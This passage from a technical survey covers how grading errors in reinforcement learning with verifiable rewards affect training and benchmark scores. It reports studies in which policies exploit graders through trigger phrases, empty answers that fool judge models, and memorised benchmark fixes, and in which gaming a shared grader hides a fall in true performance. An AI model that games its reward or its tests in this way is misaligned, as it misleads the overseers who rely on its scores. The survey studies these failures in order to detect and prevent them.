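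They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a grader that accepted any output containing a particular sequence of three tokens. All of the sequences appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
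| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Triggers that tend to accompany right answers spread through the outputs and produce a plateau, whether they start out common or rare. Common triggers that accompany wrong answers lead to collapse, as in the third row, where the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering. Rare triggers that accompany wrong answers usually fade, and training proceeds as if the grader had no fault.

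The fading is a little surprising because an output with the trigger always gets full marks and no other output can score higher, so the reward alone should make every trigger more common. A likely explanation is that every update changes the whole network. As training teaches the model to do sums properly, it also removes habits associated with wrong answers, and a rare phrase may disappear along with them before the reward can make it common.

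Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a rule that the loss depends on the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues don't state such a rule, and the four examples don't fit it well. The second and fourth rows have products of similar size, but only the second shows a clear loss. The sign of the advantage and the frequency both matter, but they don't combine as a simple product.

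### Why the initial error rate predicts little

A developer who measured error rates before training would often have ranked these graders wrongly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that one grader accepted by making it tolerate errors in only one direction. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. The model probably learned from the one-sided tolerance to guess consistently too high or too low.

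At the other extreme, a grader that rejected every answer written in English had a false negative rate near 100% when training began. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which lowered the false negative rate, and its accuracy then improved. OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified. In both cases, the grading errors only delayed improvement, though for a long time.

The effect of a grading error also depends on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never mentioned the programming language during training, so the rule that had ruined the other two models' performance had no effect on it. But its performance collapsed under most of the tolerances for small errors that Egashira and colleagues tried, while that of the other models levelled off. They think this is because it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those taught it nothing useful.

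Two faults can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the polite-word rule with the rejection of English, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the English trigger word, and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

The faults became less harmful when the grader applied them only some of the time. With the programming-language rule active in 80% of cases, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy never exploited the rule. This fits the example at the start of the section. A wrong answer with a trigger that always works earns as much as a right answer, but if the trigger works only half the time, the right answer earns twice as much on average, so training can still favor it.

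### Consulting an oracle from time to time

Longer training can't fix a plateau of this kind, so Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with the oracle at regular intervals. For the graders that had caused plateaus, using the oracle on one step in ten was enough to recover most of the lost performance, though training took longer to get there. For the programming-language rule, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the oracle on every second step.

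The oracle usually didn't remove the trigger. The policy learned to combine it with correct working, and the faulty grader still ended up accepting everything. Once that happens, the faulty grader's steps stop affecting the policy, so almost all further learning comes from the oracle steps. A 500-step run with the oracle on every tenth step has 50 of these. This explains why the method can rescue a plateau with so few oracle steps. In a collapse, the faulty grader makes the policy worse before its steps stop having an effect, and a few oracle steps aren't enough to counteract this.

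### When the answer key contains the model's own mistakes

An exact checker still gives wrong marks if the answer key is wrong. The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that a maths model trained only on incorrect answers came within about 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the "incorrect" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked equal expressions as different. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data for such reasons, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

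Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made those mistakes itself. After training on them, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC, another maths competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. The average loss across the tests grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

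These runs lasted three passes through the data, and Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after that. The gap therefore looks more like a lower final level of performance than slower learning, although three passes are too few to rule out very slow progress.

When a problem's answer key is wrong, the grader rejects every right answer, so FNR = 1 and J = −FPR. Random flips at any rate below 50% don't do this, because right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones on every problem. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 15%. If the key lists that particular wrong answer, the grader accepts 45 of every 60 wrong answers, so J is −0.75. Training on this problem makes the model worse at it, and each further pass through the data repeats the same error.

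When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the key, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Almost no answer would match an arbitrary wrong number, so J would be close to zero, which predicts little change. GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason for the drop. With groups of 16, a single lucky match gets an advantage of about +3.9, so the few updates that occur strongly reinforce answers that matched by chance.

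During training, the model earned rewards 149% higher on its own mistakes than on correct answers, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Its outputs also became less varied. It solved more problems than the untrained model on a single attempt, but fewer when both had several attempts. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias.

Gupta and Joshi instead list these labels among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. The 149% figure seems to contradict them, but they are partly right, because each wrong label applies to only one problem. The policy therefore can't learn one trick that works on every problem, as it could with the polite word. This may be why accuracy declined steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, without the sudden collapse that some triggers cause.

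Better algorithms did not make up for the wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including DAPO and the forward correction, with 50% of the labels wrong. None gained more than 2 points on all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct labels.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on a corrected version. On a test set that other people had corrected, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples. This comparison uses natural errors and much larger models than most experiments on grading errors, so it is some of the best evidence that faulty labels hold back realistic training.

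### Rule-based and model-based graders in training

Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one that ran the Montezuma's Revenge experiments) made the most direct comparison of real graders. Gupta and Joshi report that the rule-based graders in this comparison accepted almost no wrong maths answers but rejected 7% to 14% of right ones on average. On general science questions, the graders rejected 42% to 65% of right answers.

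A language model can recognise many correct answers that rules miss. The model-based graders were more accurate than the rules on a fixed set of answers, but they were easier to exploit. Training with a fine-tuned judge went well until about step 450. After that, the judge's scores kept rising while true performance, as measured by the oracle, fell. The rule-based grader limited the policy's improvement by rejecting correct answers, but it did not cause this kind of reversal.

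In up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled judge models that write out their reasoning. Judge models that give a verdict without doing so resisted the same patterns and remained reliable during training. A grader that applied the rules first and then a model improved the final score by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

The policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment took hundreds of steps to find the judge's weakness, so a shorter run would have made the judge look safe. The delay varies a lot between graders. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems with a pass/fail judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. With a checker for logic puzzles, the gap between training reward and true performance appeared around step 250.

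Retraining the pass/fail judge on outputs it had wrongly passed reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found weaknesses in the retrained judges, so the fix may last only until a policy finds another.

Some systematic false positives remain harmless for a long time. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete unit tests accepted wrong programs throughout 800 steps of training. These false positives inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but they did not become more common, and accuracy on other problems barely changed. The gaps in such tests differ from problem to problem, which may make them harder to exploit than a judge that wrongly accepts the same pattern every time.

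## How much of a flat score is the grader's own error?

Grading errors distort both what a policy learns and the score it gets. If the grader rejects some right answers, even a policy that makes no mistakes will score below 100%. When the error rates are known and constant, simple algebra recovers true performance from the score. Audits of real graders and benchmarks show how often the error rates are unknown or variable.

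### From the measured score to the true one

Let t be the share of problems the policy really gets right. The grader accepts a share 1 − FNR of the right answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

measured score = (1 − FNR) × t + FPR × (1 − t) = FPR + J × t

A perfect policy scores 1 − FNR, and a policy that is always wrong scores FPR. Solving for t gives

t = (measured score − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which statisticians have used since 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

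Suppose FPR = 0.02 and FNR = 0.10, so J = 0.88 and the highest honest score is 0.90. A fitted asymptote of 0.61, like that of the standard ScaleRL run, would correspond to true performance of (0.61 − 0.02) / 0.88 ≈ 0.67. Of the 39 points missing from a perfect score, grading errors would account for 6 and the policy's mistakes for 33. These error rates are invented and don't describe ScaleRL's checker or the grader behind any other published curve.

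The correction can also lower a score. The language-model judge in the first section had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%. With that judge, a measured score of 0.61 would mean a true score of 0.55, because the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right ones it rejects.

If the grader's error rates are constant, the score rises by J times the gain in true performance, so with J = 0.88 a gain of 5 points appears as 4.4. In the ScaleRL formula, constant errors would change the starting score and the asymptote but not the midpoint or the steepness. The score can therefore go flat while true performance keeps climbing only if J is close to zero, the remaining gain is too small to see, or the error rates change during training.

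### The uncertainty in a corrected score

Dividing by J magnifies any uncertainty in the measured score. A margin of ±0.02 becomes ±0.023 at J = 0.88, ±0.04 at J = 0.5 and ±0.20 at J = 0.1. The error rates are estimates too, usually from a sample of answers that people have checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (a different group from the one behind *ROBOREWARD*), combine both sources of uncertainty:

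Var(t) ≈ [Var(measured) + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J²

where m₀ is the number of wrong answers in the hand-checked sample and m₁ the number of right ones. They apply this to a simple pass rate. For a fitted asymptote, the first term would be the variance of the fit.

Suppose the fit gives 0.61 with a 95% margin of ±0.02. In the hand-checked sample, the grader rejected 10 of 100 right answers and accepted 2 of 100 wrong ones. If those error rates were exact, the 95% interval for true performance would be 0.65 to 0.69. Including their uncertainty widens it to 0.62 to 0.72. A more precise fit would barely help, but hand-checking 1,000 answers of each kind would narrow the interval to 0.64 to 0.70.

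Nearly all the extra width in this example comes from the estimate of FNR, so most of the checking should go to right answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot sample, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the rest. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each sample, so that a small sample with no errors doesn't imply that the grader never errs.

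Small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language-model judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three titles in the hand-labelled sample were missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration examples for each of two experimental conditions. The automatic scorer put the difference between the conditions at 11.3 points. The correction cut it to 3.2, while a language model used as the main rater gave 7.0. The interval around the corrected value included zero, so it couldn't establish that the conditions differed.

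### When the correction fails

The hand-checked sample doesn't need the same share of right answers as the test. A sample from an early checkpoint that fails most problems can still be used to correct a later checkpoint's score, provided the grader's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same for both checkpoints. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance. Reinforcement learning is likely to break it, because training changes the policy's answers.

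A grader's average false-negative rate (FNR), the share of right answers it rejects, can change during training partly because the grader may reject more right answers to hard problems than to easy ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge without an answer key rejected 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. In a hypothetical test, half the problems are easy and half are hard. The grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects 1% of right answers to the easy problems and 50% of right answers to the hard ones. The policy solves 95% of the easy problems throughout, and training raises its success on the hard ones from 40% to 80%. True performance rises by 20 points, from 67.5% to 87.5%, but the measured score rises by only 10, from 57% to 67%. Correcting both scores with the average FNR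 from before training gives a gain of 12 points, which is 8 points too low, even though the correction was exactly right at the start.

The judge's FPR also depends on the policy's ability. In the same work by Zhou and colleagues, the judge accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from strong ones, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. If a policy has improved since the FPR was measured, correcting its new score with the old FPR would overstate its true performance, possibly by a lot.

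Errors also repeat across rollouts on the same prompt. Xin, whose audit Gupta and Joshi cite, found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across groups of eight rollouts, where 0 would mean independent failures and 1 identical ones. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight such verdicts carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. If the 200 hand-checked answers above came from only 25 prompts, they would be equivalent to about 42 answers to different prompts, and the interval would be far too narrow. Differences in prompt difficulty might explain part of this correlation, but the interval has to allow for it either way.

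*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole papers, so that related comparisons stay together, and redrawing the classifier's error rates each time. This method still assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 classified pairs, so it doesn't account for rates that differ between groups.

### Error rates found in audits

Published figures for grader errors often use different denominators. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based maths checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker's false negative rate (FNR) is a different figure, the share of all correct answers that it rejects. If the checker accepted only correct answers, its FNR would be about 20% if it rejected 40% of all answers, and about 4% if it rejected 10%.

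A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Xin compared two configurations of the same maths library and found that they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of answers equivalent to the reference. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer formats the checker was supposed to handle. Knowing which library an evaluation used is therefore not enough to know the checker's error rate.

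Unit tests often accept wrong programs because they leave cases out. When Liu and colleagues expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Extended tests can also reject correct programs. Zhang found that the original tests of MBPP, another such set, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of those accepted programs were wrong. Treating the extended tests as error-free would roughly double the estimated false-positive rate of the original tests.

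A language-model judge's error rate depends heavily on whether the answers are designed to fool it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger models on medical questions and found that it wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. Zhao and colleagues gave judges empty answers, which were either single symbols or stock phrases that open a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. Such attacks measure what a policy might learn to exploit, but they are weak evidence of the judge's error rate on ordinary answers, so 80.6% would be the wrong value to use in the correction formula for a normal test.

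### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Grading errors have affected some of the most widely reported scores in AI. The table compares three benchmarks that their users or maintainers audited.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 (public set) | 350 |
| Problems reviewed in depth | 138 that one model often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged | AI-assisted review of the set, then human review |
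| Judged faulty | 82, or 16% of all problems | 200 or 249, or 27% or 34% of all | 147, or 42% of all |

In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs in Python software using only the code and a description of each bug. Each fix must pass all of the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one.

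They found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function by a name the task never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the task description didn't mention, such as a task that described one bug but had tests for three.

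The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model kept failing them, so it can't be extended to the other 362. If the other 362 were all sound and the 82 faulty ones impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% fails about 96 problems, so the faults could explain up to 82 of its failures. On that assumption, faulty problems would account for most of the slowdown.

The faulty problems weren't strictly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost unsolvable, and in one case it recalled a parameter name from the software's release notes in its reasoning. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions word for word. Memorised details let a model pass tests that would reject an independent solution, so the score partly measured exposure to the benchmark. The audit's choice of problems also meant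 it would mostly miss tests that were too lenient. Rajan, in work described by Gupta and Joshi, looked for such tests directly and found that 28.5% of the sampled tasks had an incorrect patch that passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

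The 30% figure doesn't cap the score at 70%, since the best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests don't check the whole feature. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category and the engineers 9.4%. The agents found other faults in another 23.3% of tasks, and the best model must have passed some of those too to reach 80.3%. Because there are errors in both directions, the score could be too high or too low, and the audit doesn't show which.

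A rapidly rising score also does not rule out broken tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Pro were still climbing fast when OpenAI examined it. A larger share of its tasks were judged broken than in SWE-bench Verified, although the two audits selected tasks differently.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. A program compares each answer with a reference answer. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, early human reviews suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, after human review, was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the June update corrected 135 problems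 and removed 12.

Scores rose sharply on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports new scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. Rankings changed little, which suggests that the errors had lowered most models' scores together.

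The corrected answers probably explain most of the jump, but the two scores come from different dates and from a secondary source. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If the grader had marked every right answer to those 19 wrong, and GPT-5.5 could solve 72.5% of the sound problems, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 45% on the old version. That leaves roughly 10 of the 37 points unexplained. The faulty problems may have been easier than average, the test settings may have differed, or some of the gap may be chance, since the new score has a margin of about 7 points.

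Under the same assumption, the highest score a model could have honestly earned on the old Tier 4 was about 62%. Anyone who saw scores level off near 60% might have concluded that models had reached their limit in research-level maths, when they had solved nearly all the correctly marked problems.

### When one grader trains and tests the policy

A training grader changes the model, whereas a faulty benchmark only misreports what the model can do. When the same program is used for both training and evaluation, training pushes the policy towards exactly the mistakes that the evaluation fails to detect.

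In the example with a true level of 0.67 and a measured score of 0.61, suppose the policy learns to trigger false positives, so FPR rises from 2% to 32% while true performance falls to 0.50. FNR stays at 10%. The measured score is still 0.32 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.61, so the curve looks flat even though the policy has lost 17 points. A separate grader that kept the original error rates would have shown a fall from 0.61 to 0.46.

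Testing on new problems doesn't solve this, because a trick that exploits the grader's errors can work on them too. In an extreme case that Gupta and Joshi report from Ye and colleagues, the answer key was the policy's own majority answer. Rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

Adding a second grader helps only if its mistakes differ from the first grader's. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which policies trained on judges that reason before deciding learned to write outputs that also fooled the reference judge. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by a language model. Kohli found that nine frontier judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

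Reading a small sample of accepted answers can reveal grader errors that don't show up in the score. In the example above, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong at first, and 26% are wrong after the policy learns to exploit the grader. Someone who reads 30 accepted answers at each stage would usually find no errors in the first sample and about eight in the second. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and separately reporting which grader produced the evaluation scores.

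## Which experiments can tell a reward limit from other limits?

Correcting a score for grading errors shows how well a policy performs, but not why it stopped improving. To find the cause, researchers have to record an oracle score during training, check that the curve has flattened, and then change one factor at a time to see whether the score settles at a different level. Each of these steps appears in published studies.

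### Recording two scores

The training log should show an oracle score next to the training reward. If the oracle is too slow or expensive to grade every rollout, it can grade a sample. With 500 rollouts on different prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points when half are correct. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 rollouts.

Comparing the training reward with the oracle score can rule out some explanations for a plateau. If the training reward rises while the oracle score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the grader or memorising the training problems. Testing the policy on new problems can distinguish these two causes. If the oracle score rises while the training reward stays flat, the plateau is a measurement error. If both are flat, most explanations remain possible.

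Comparing the grader's marks with the oracle's helps explain groups of rollouts that all receive the same mark. If the grader accepts a whole group and the oracle agrees, the policy has mastered the problem. If the oracle disagrees, the policy is being rewarded for wrong answers. If the grader rejects a whole group, the problem may be too hard for the policy, or the grader may have rejected correct answers.

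Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the final and the best checkpoint, because reporting only the best can hide a collapse. They also advise against treating entropy as a sign of healthy training.

### Checking that the curve has flattened

Predicting later scores from earlier ones, as Khatri and colleagues did, is a useful check on a suspected plateau. If later scores are consistently above the prediction, the fitted ceiling is too low. But a successful prediction is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems, because a run that is improving slowly and a run that has a ceiling can look the same for a long time.

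Two invented runs follow the ScaleRL formula and start from a pass rate of 0.20. The slow run has A = 0.61, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.2. The capped run has A = 0.55, C_mid = 3,900 GPU-hours and B = 1.5.

| GPU-hours | Slow run | Capped run |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 8,000 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| 16,000 | 0.529 | 0.512 |
| 32,000 | 0.570 | 0.536 |
| 64,000 | 0.592 | 0.545 |

At 16,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by less than 0.02, even though the ceilings differ by 0.06. By then the slow run has made 80% of its total gain. At 32,000 GPU-hours it has made 90%, and the gap between the curves is large enough to see.

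It is therefore reasonable to require every run in the comparison to reach at least about 90% of its own gain. That percentage depends on the fitted ceiling, which is the quantity in doubt, so it is safer to check that the slope against the logarithm of compute has fallen to about a third of its peak, its expected value at 90%. Stopping all runs after the same number of steps isn't enough, because the slower ones will be further from their ceilings.

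Shen and colleagues' larger chess models were still improving when training ended, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the part they had observed. This fit allows a comparison of learning speeds, but not an estimate of where performance would level off.

### Changing one factor at a time

Once the curve has flattened, the experimenter makes several copies of the plateau checkpoint and trains each with the same extra compute. One copy continues unchanged. The others each get one change:

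- a more accurate grader, or the oracle itself
- new tasks of suitable difficulty, marked by the old grader
- a different recipe, such as another loss function, higher precision or a longer answer limit

The unchanged copy is essential because restarting a run can itself alter the curve, for example by resetting the learning rate. If the unchanged copy also starts improving, the restart may have caused the jump in the other copies, rather than the changes made to them.

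Unlike the other possible limits, the starting model cannot be replaced in an existing checkpoint, so testing it means training a larger or better-pretrained model from the beginning with the original grader, tasks and recipe.

| Outcome on the oracle score | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|
| The unchanged copy keeps rising | The run had not reached its ceiling |
| A better grader raises the final level | Reward limit |
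| A better grader brings the same level sooner | Grading errors were slowing learning |
| New tasks raise the level with the old grader | The old tasks were exhausted or too hard |
| A different recipe raises it | Recipe limit |
| A stronger starting model raises it | Limit of the original model |
| Only a combination of changes raises it | Two limits at once |
| Random rewards raise it about as much | The gain did not depend on correct grading |
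| Nothing raises it | The test is near its maximum, or the changes were too small |

These diagnoses can overlap. A larger model may get past a plateau that a better grader would also have raised, and harder tasks can reduce the damage from a noisy grader. Separating the effects of the grader and the tasks takes four copies of the model, each trained with a different combination: old grader with old tasks, new grader with old tasks, old grader with new tasks, and new grader with new tasks. RLVE's new tasks came with new graders, so its gains could come from either.

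A better grader can also fail to help at the plateau even though the old grader caused it. By then the policy may have lost useful ways of solving problems or picked up habits that are hard to remove. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the trigger word usually persisted after the switch to an oracle. Switching graders at the plateau therefore tests only whether better grading can rescue the existing policy. If the switch doesn't help, a second run should use the better grader from the start to test whether it would have prevented the plateau.

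### A dose-response test for random errors

If random errors lower the ceiling, more errors should lower it further. A dose-response test checks this by adding errors to an accurate grader at several rates. For example, the experimenter could set the false positive rate to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 while keeping the false negative rate at zero, then do the reverse. Including a clean control, that makes seven settings. The oracle scores every policy, and training uses no KL penalty because the penalty would lower the ceiling by itself.

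The two kinds of error need separate tests because they slow learning at different times. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, an FPR of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.5 both give J = 0.5, but integrating their equation gives these training times, as multiples of the time with a perfect grader:

| Change in accuracy | FPR = 0.5, FNR = 0 | FPR = 0, FNR = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% to 95% | 1.5 | 2.9 |

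In this theory, neither false positives nor false negatives lower the ceiling, but stopping all the runs early would make false positives look more damaging, and stopping them late would make false negatives look more damaging. At a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.8, the second stage takes about 5.6 times as long as with a perfect grader, so the noisiest runs have to be several times longer than the clean one.

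If errors only slow learning, the fitted ceiling A should stay the same as the error rate rises, while C_mid grows or B shrinks. One test is to fit the early data twice, once with a single A shared by all the settings and once with a separate A for each. If the fit with a shared A predicts the later scores just as well, the data give no reason to think that errors lower the ceiling.

Each setting also needs several seeds. In three repeats, Khatri and colleagues found ceilings within 0.015 of each other, which suggests a standard deviation of around 0.009. With that much variation, an experiment with three seeds per setting could detect a difference of roughly 0.02. The estimate is rough, and noisy runs may well vary more.

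The compute required is a serious obstacle. Seven settings with three seeds make 21 runs. If each clean run takes 16,000 GPU-hours and each noisy one takes three times as long, the total is about 912,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the compute of the entire ScaleRL study. The table of noisy-training results in Gupta and Joshi's survey gives scores and descriptions of the outcomes but no fitted asymptotes. Khatri and colleagues fitted asymptotes at large scale but didn't vary the error rate. Neither source can show whether A falls as grading noise increases.

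A small version would take much less compute. Shen and colleagues were able to fit ceilings for their 20-million-parameter chess models, and their puzzles have exact solutions, so researchers could add errors to the grading and use the original grader as the oracle. It would be worth repeating the test with errors that stay the same each time an answer is graded, as a real checker's errors often do.

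### What happened when researchers improved the grader

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the grader comparison in the protocol. It adds a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to a rule-based maths checker. The model processes only the answers that the rules reject, and it can overturn the rejection. This added about 6% to the computation needed for training.

The experiment compared training with and without TinyV on two seven-billion-parameter models. For each model, both runs began from the same starting point and used 5,000 problems chosen because the rules had rejected right answers to them. The table shows how much TinyV changed the final score, in percentage points.

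| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH-500 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check with rules. Without it, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The AMC percentages match a test of 83 questions, so the first model's drop on AMC was one question.

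The evaluation graders may have hidden some of TinyV's benefit. Xu and colleagues scored HardVerify-Math with a language model but the other tests with the rule-based checker. If TinyV taught a policy to give right answers in forms the rules don't cover, the checker would have marked them wrong.

Xu and colleagues report both faster learning and higher final scores, but their evidence for faster learning is stronger. Early in training, the rules found no correct rollout for about 50% of the prompts, while the language models used to check the rules found none for only 35%. The policy could have learned something from the 15% of prompts that made up the difference, but the rules wrongly rejected their correct rollouts, so every rollout for a given prompt got the same mark. This gap narrowed later in training, as it would if false rejections mainly delayed learning. The paper's mathematical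 result concerns the size of each update and doesn't establish that false rejections lower the ceiling.

A larger gain in grading accuracy improved the result even less. *xVerify* (2025) reported that even the smallest of its family of answer-checking models, with half a billion parameters, was more accurate than every other method tested except GPT-4o. According to Gupta and Joshi, replacing the rule-based checker Math-Verify with xVerify during training improved the result by only 0.8 points.

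*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far apart the two graders are. It has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. Because right and wrong responses are equally common, J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

| Type of answer | Math-Verify | xVerify, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% (J = 0.71) | 93.8% (J = 0.88) |
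| Expression | 75.6% (J = 0.51) | 89.6% (J = 0.79) |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% (J = 0.10) | 95.2% (J = 0.90) |
| Text | 51.6% (J = 0.03) | 89.2% (J = 0.78) |
| All | 66.95% (J = 0.34) | 91.95% (J = 0.84) |

### Why better grading often bought so little

The mix of answer types may be part of the explanation. Switching from Math-Verify to xVerify raises J from 0.34 to 0.84 when averaged over the benchmark's four answer types, but only from 0.71 to 0.88 if nearly all the training problems have numerical answers.

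Policies also adapt to their graders. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put their answers in the box command that Math-Verify looks for. Once a policy does this, it avoids many of the false negatives that the checker produces on other models' answers, so a better grader has fewer mistakes to fix.

Even when the extra accuracy carries over to training, it may mainly speed up learning, so the difference between the two policies disappears once both stop improving. Alternatively, the grader may never have been the limit.

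A more accurate grader can also introduce new errors that the policy learns to exploit, as happened after about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge described earlier. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

Accuracy still matters when it is low enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in the training experiments for VerifyBench, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If those figures come from the balanced benchmark, 81% corresponds to J = 0.62. Random errors at that rate should only slow learning, so the decline probably came from errors that repeat. The thresholds may not apply to other policies, and they leave the effect of accuracies between 81% and 92% unclear.

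Accuracy also depends on the proportion of right answers in the test. VerifyBench-Hard contains 1,000 responses on which strong models disagreed, and 709 of them are wrong. A grader that rejected every response would score 70.9%, only slightly below GPT-4o's 72.6%, but its J would be zero and a policy could learn nothing from it.

### A preregistered test of leaky unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, changed only the grader, keeping the starting model, problems, random seeds and number of steps the same. The experiment used 250 short Python problems from MBPP. One group of policies trained on the original tests, which average about three per problem and let many wrong programs through. The other trained on about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang committed to the main analysis before collecting the data.

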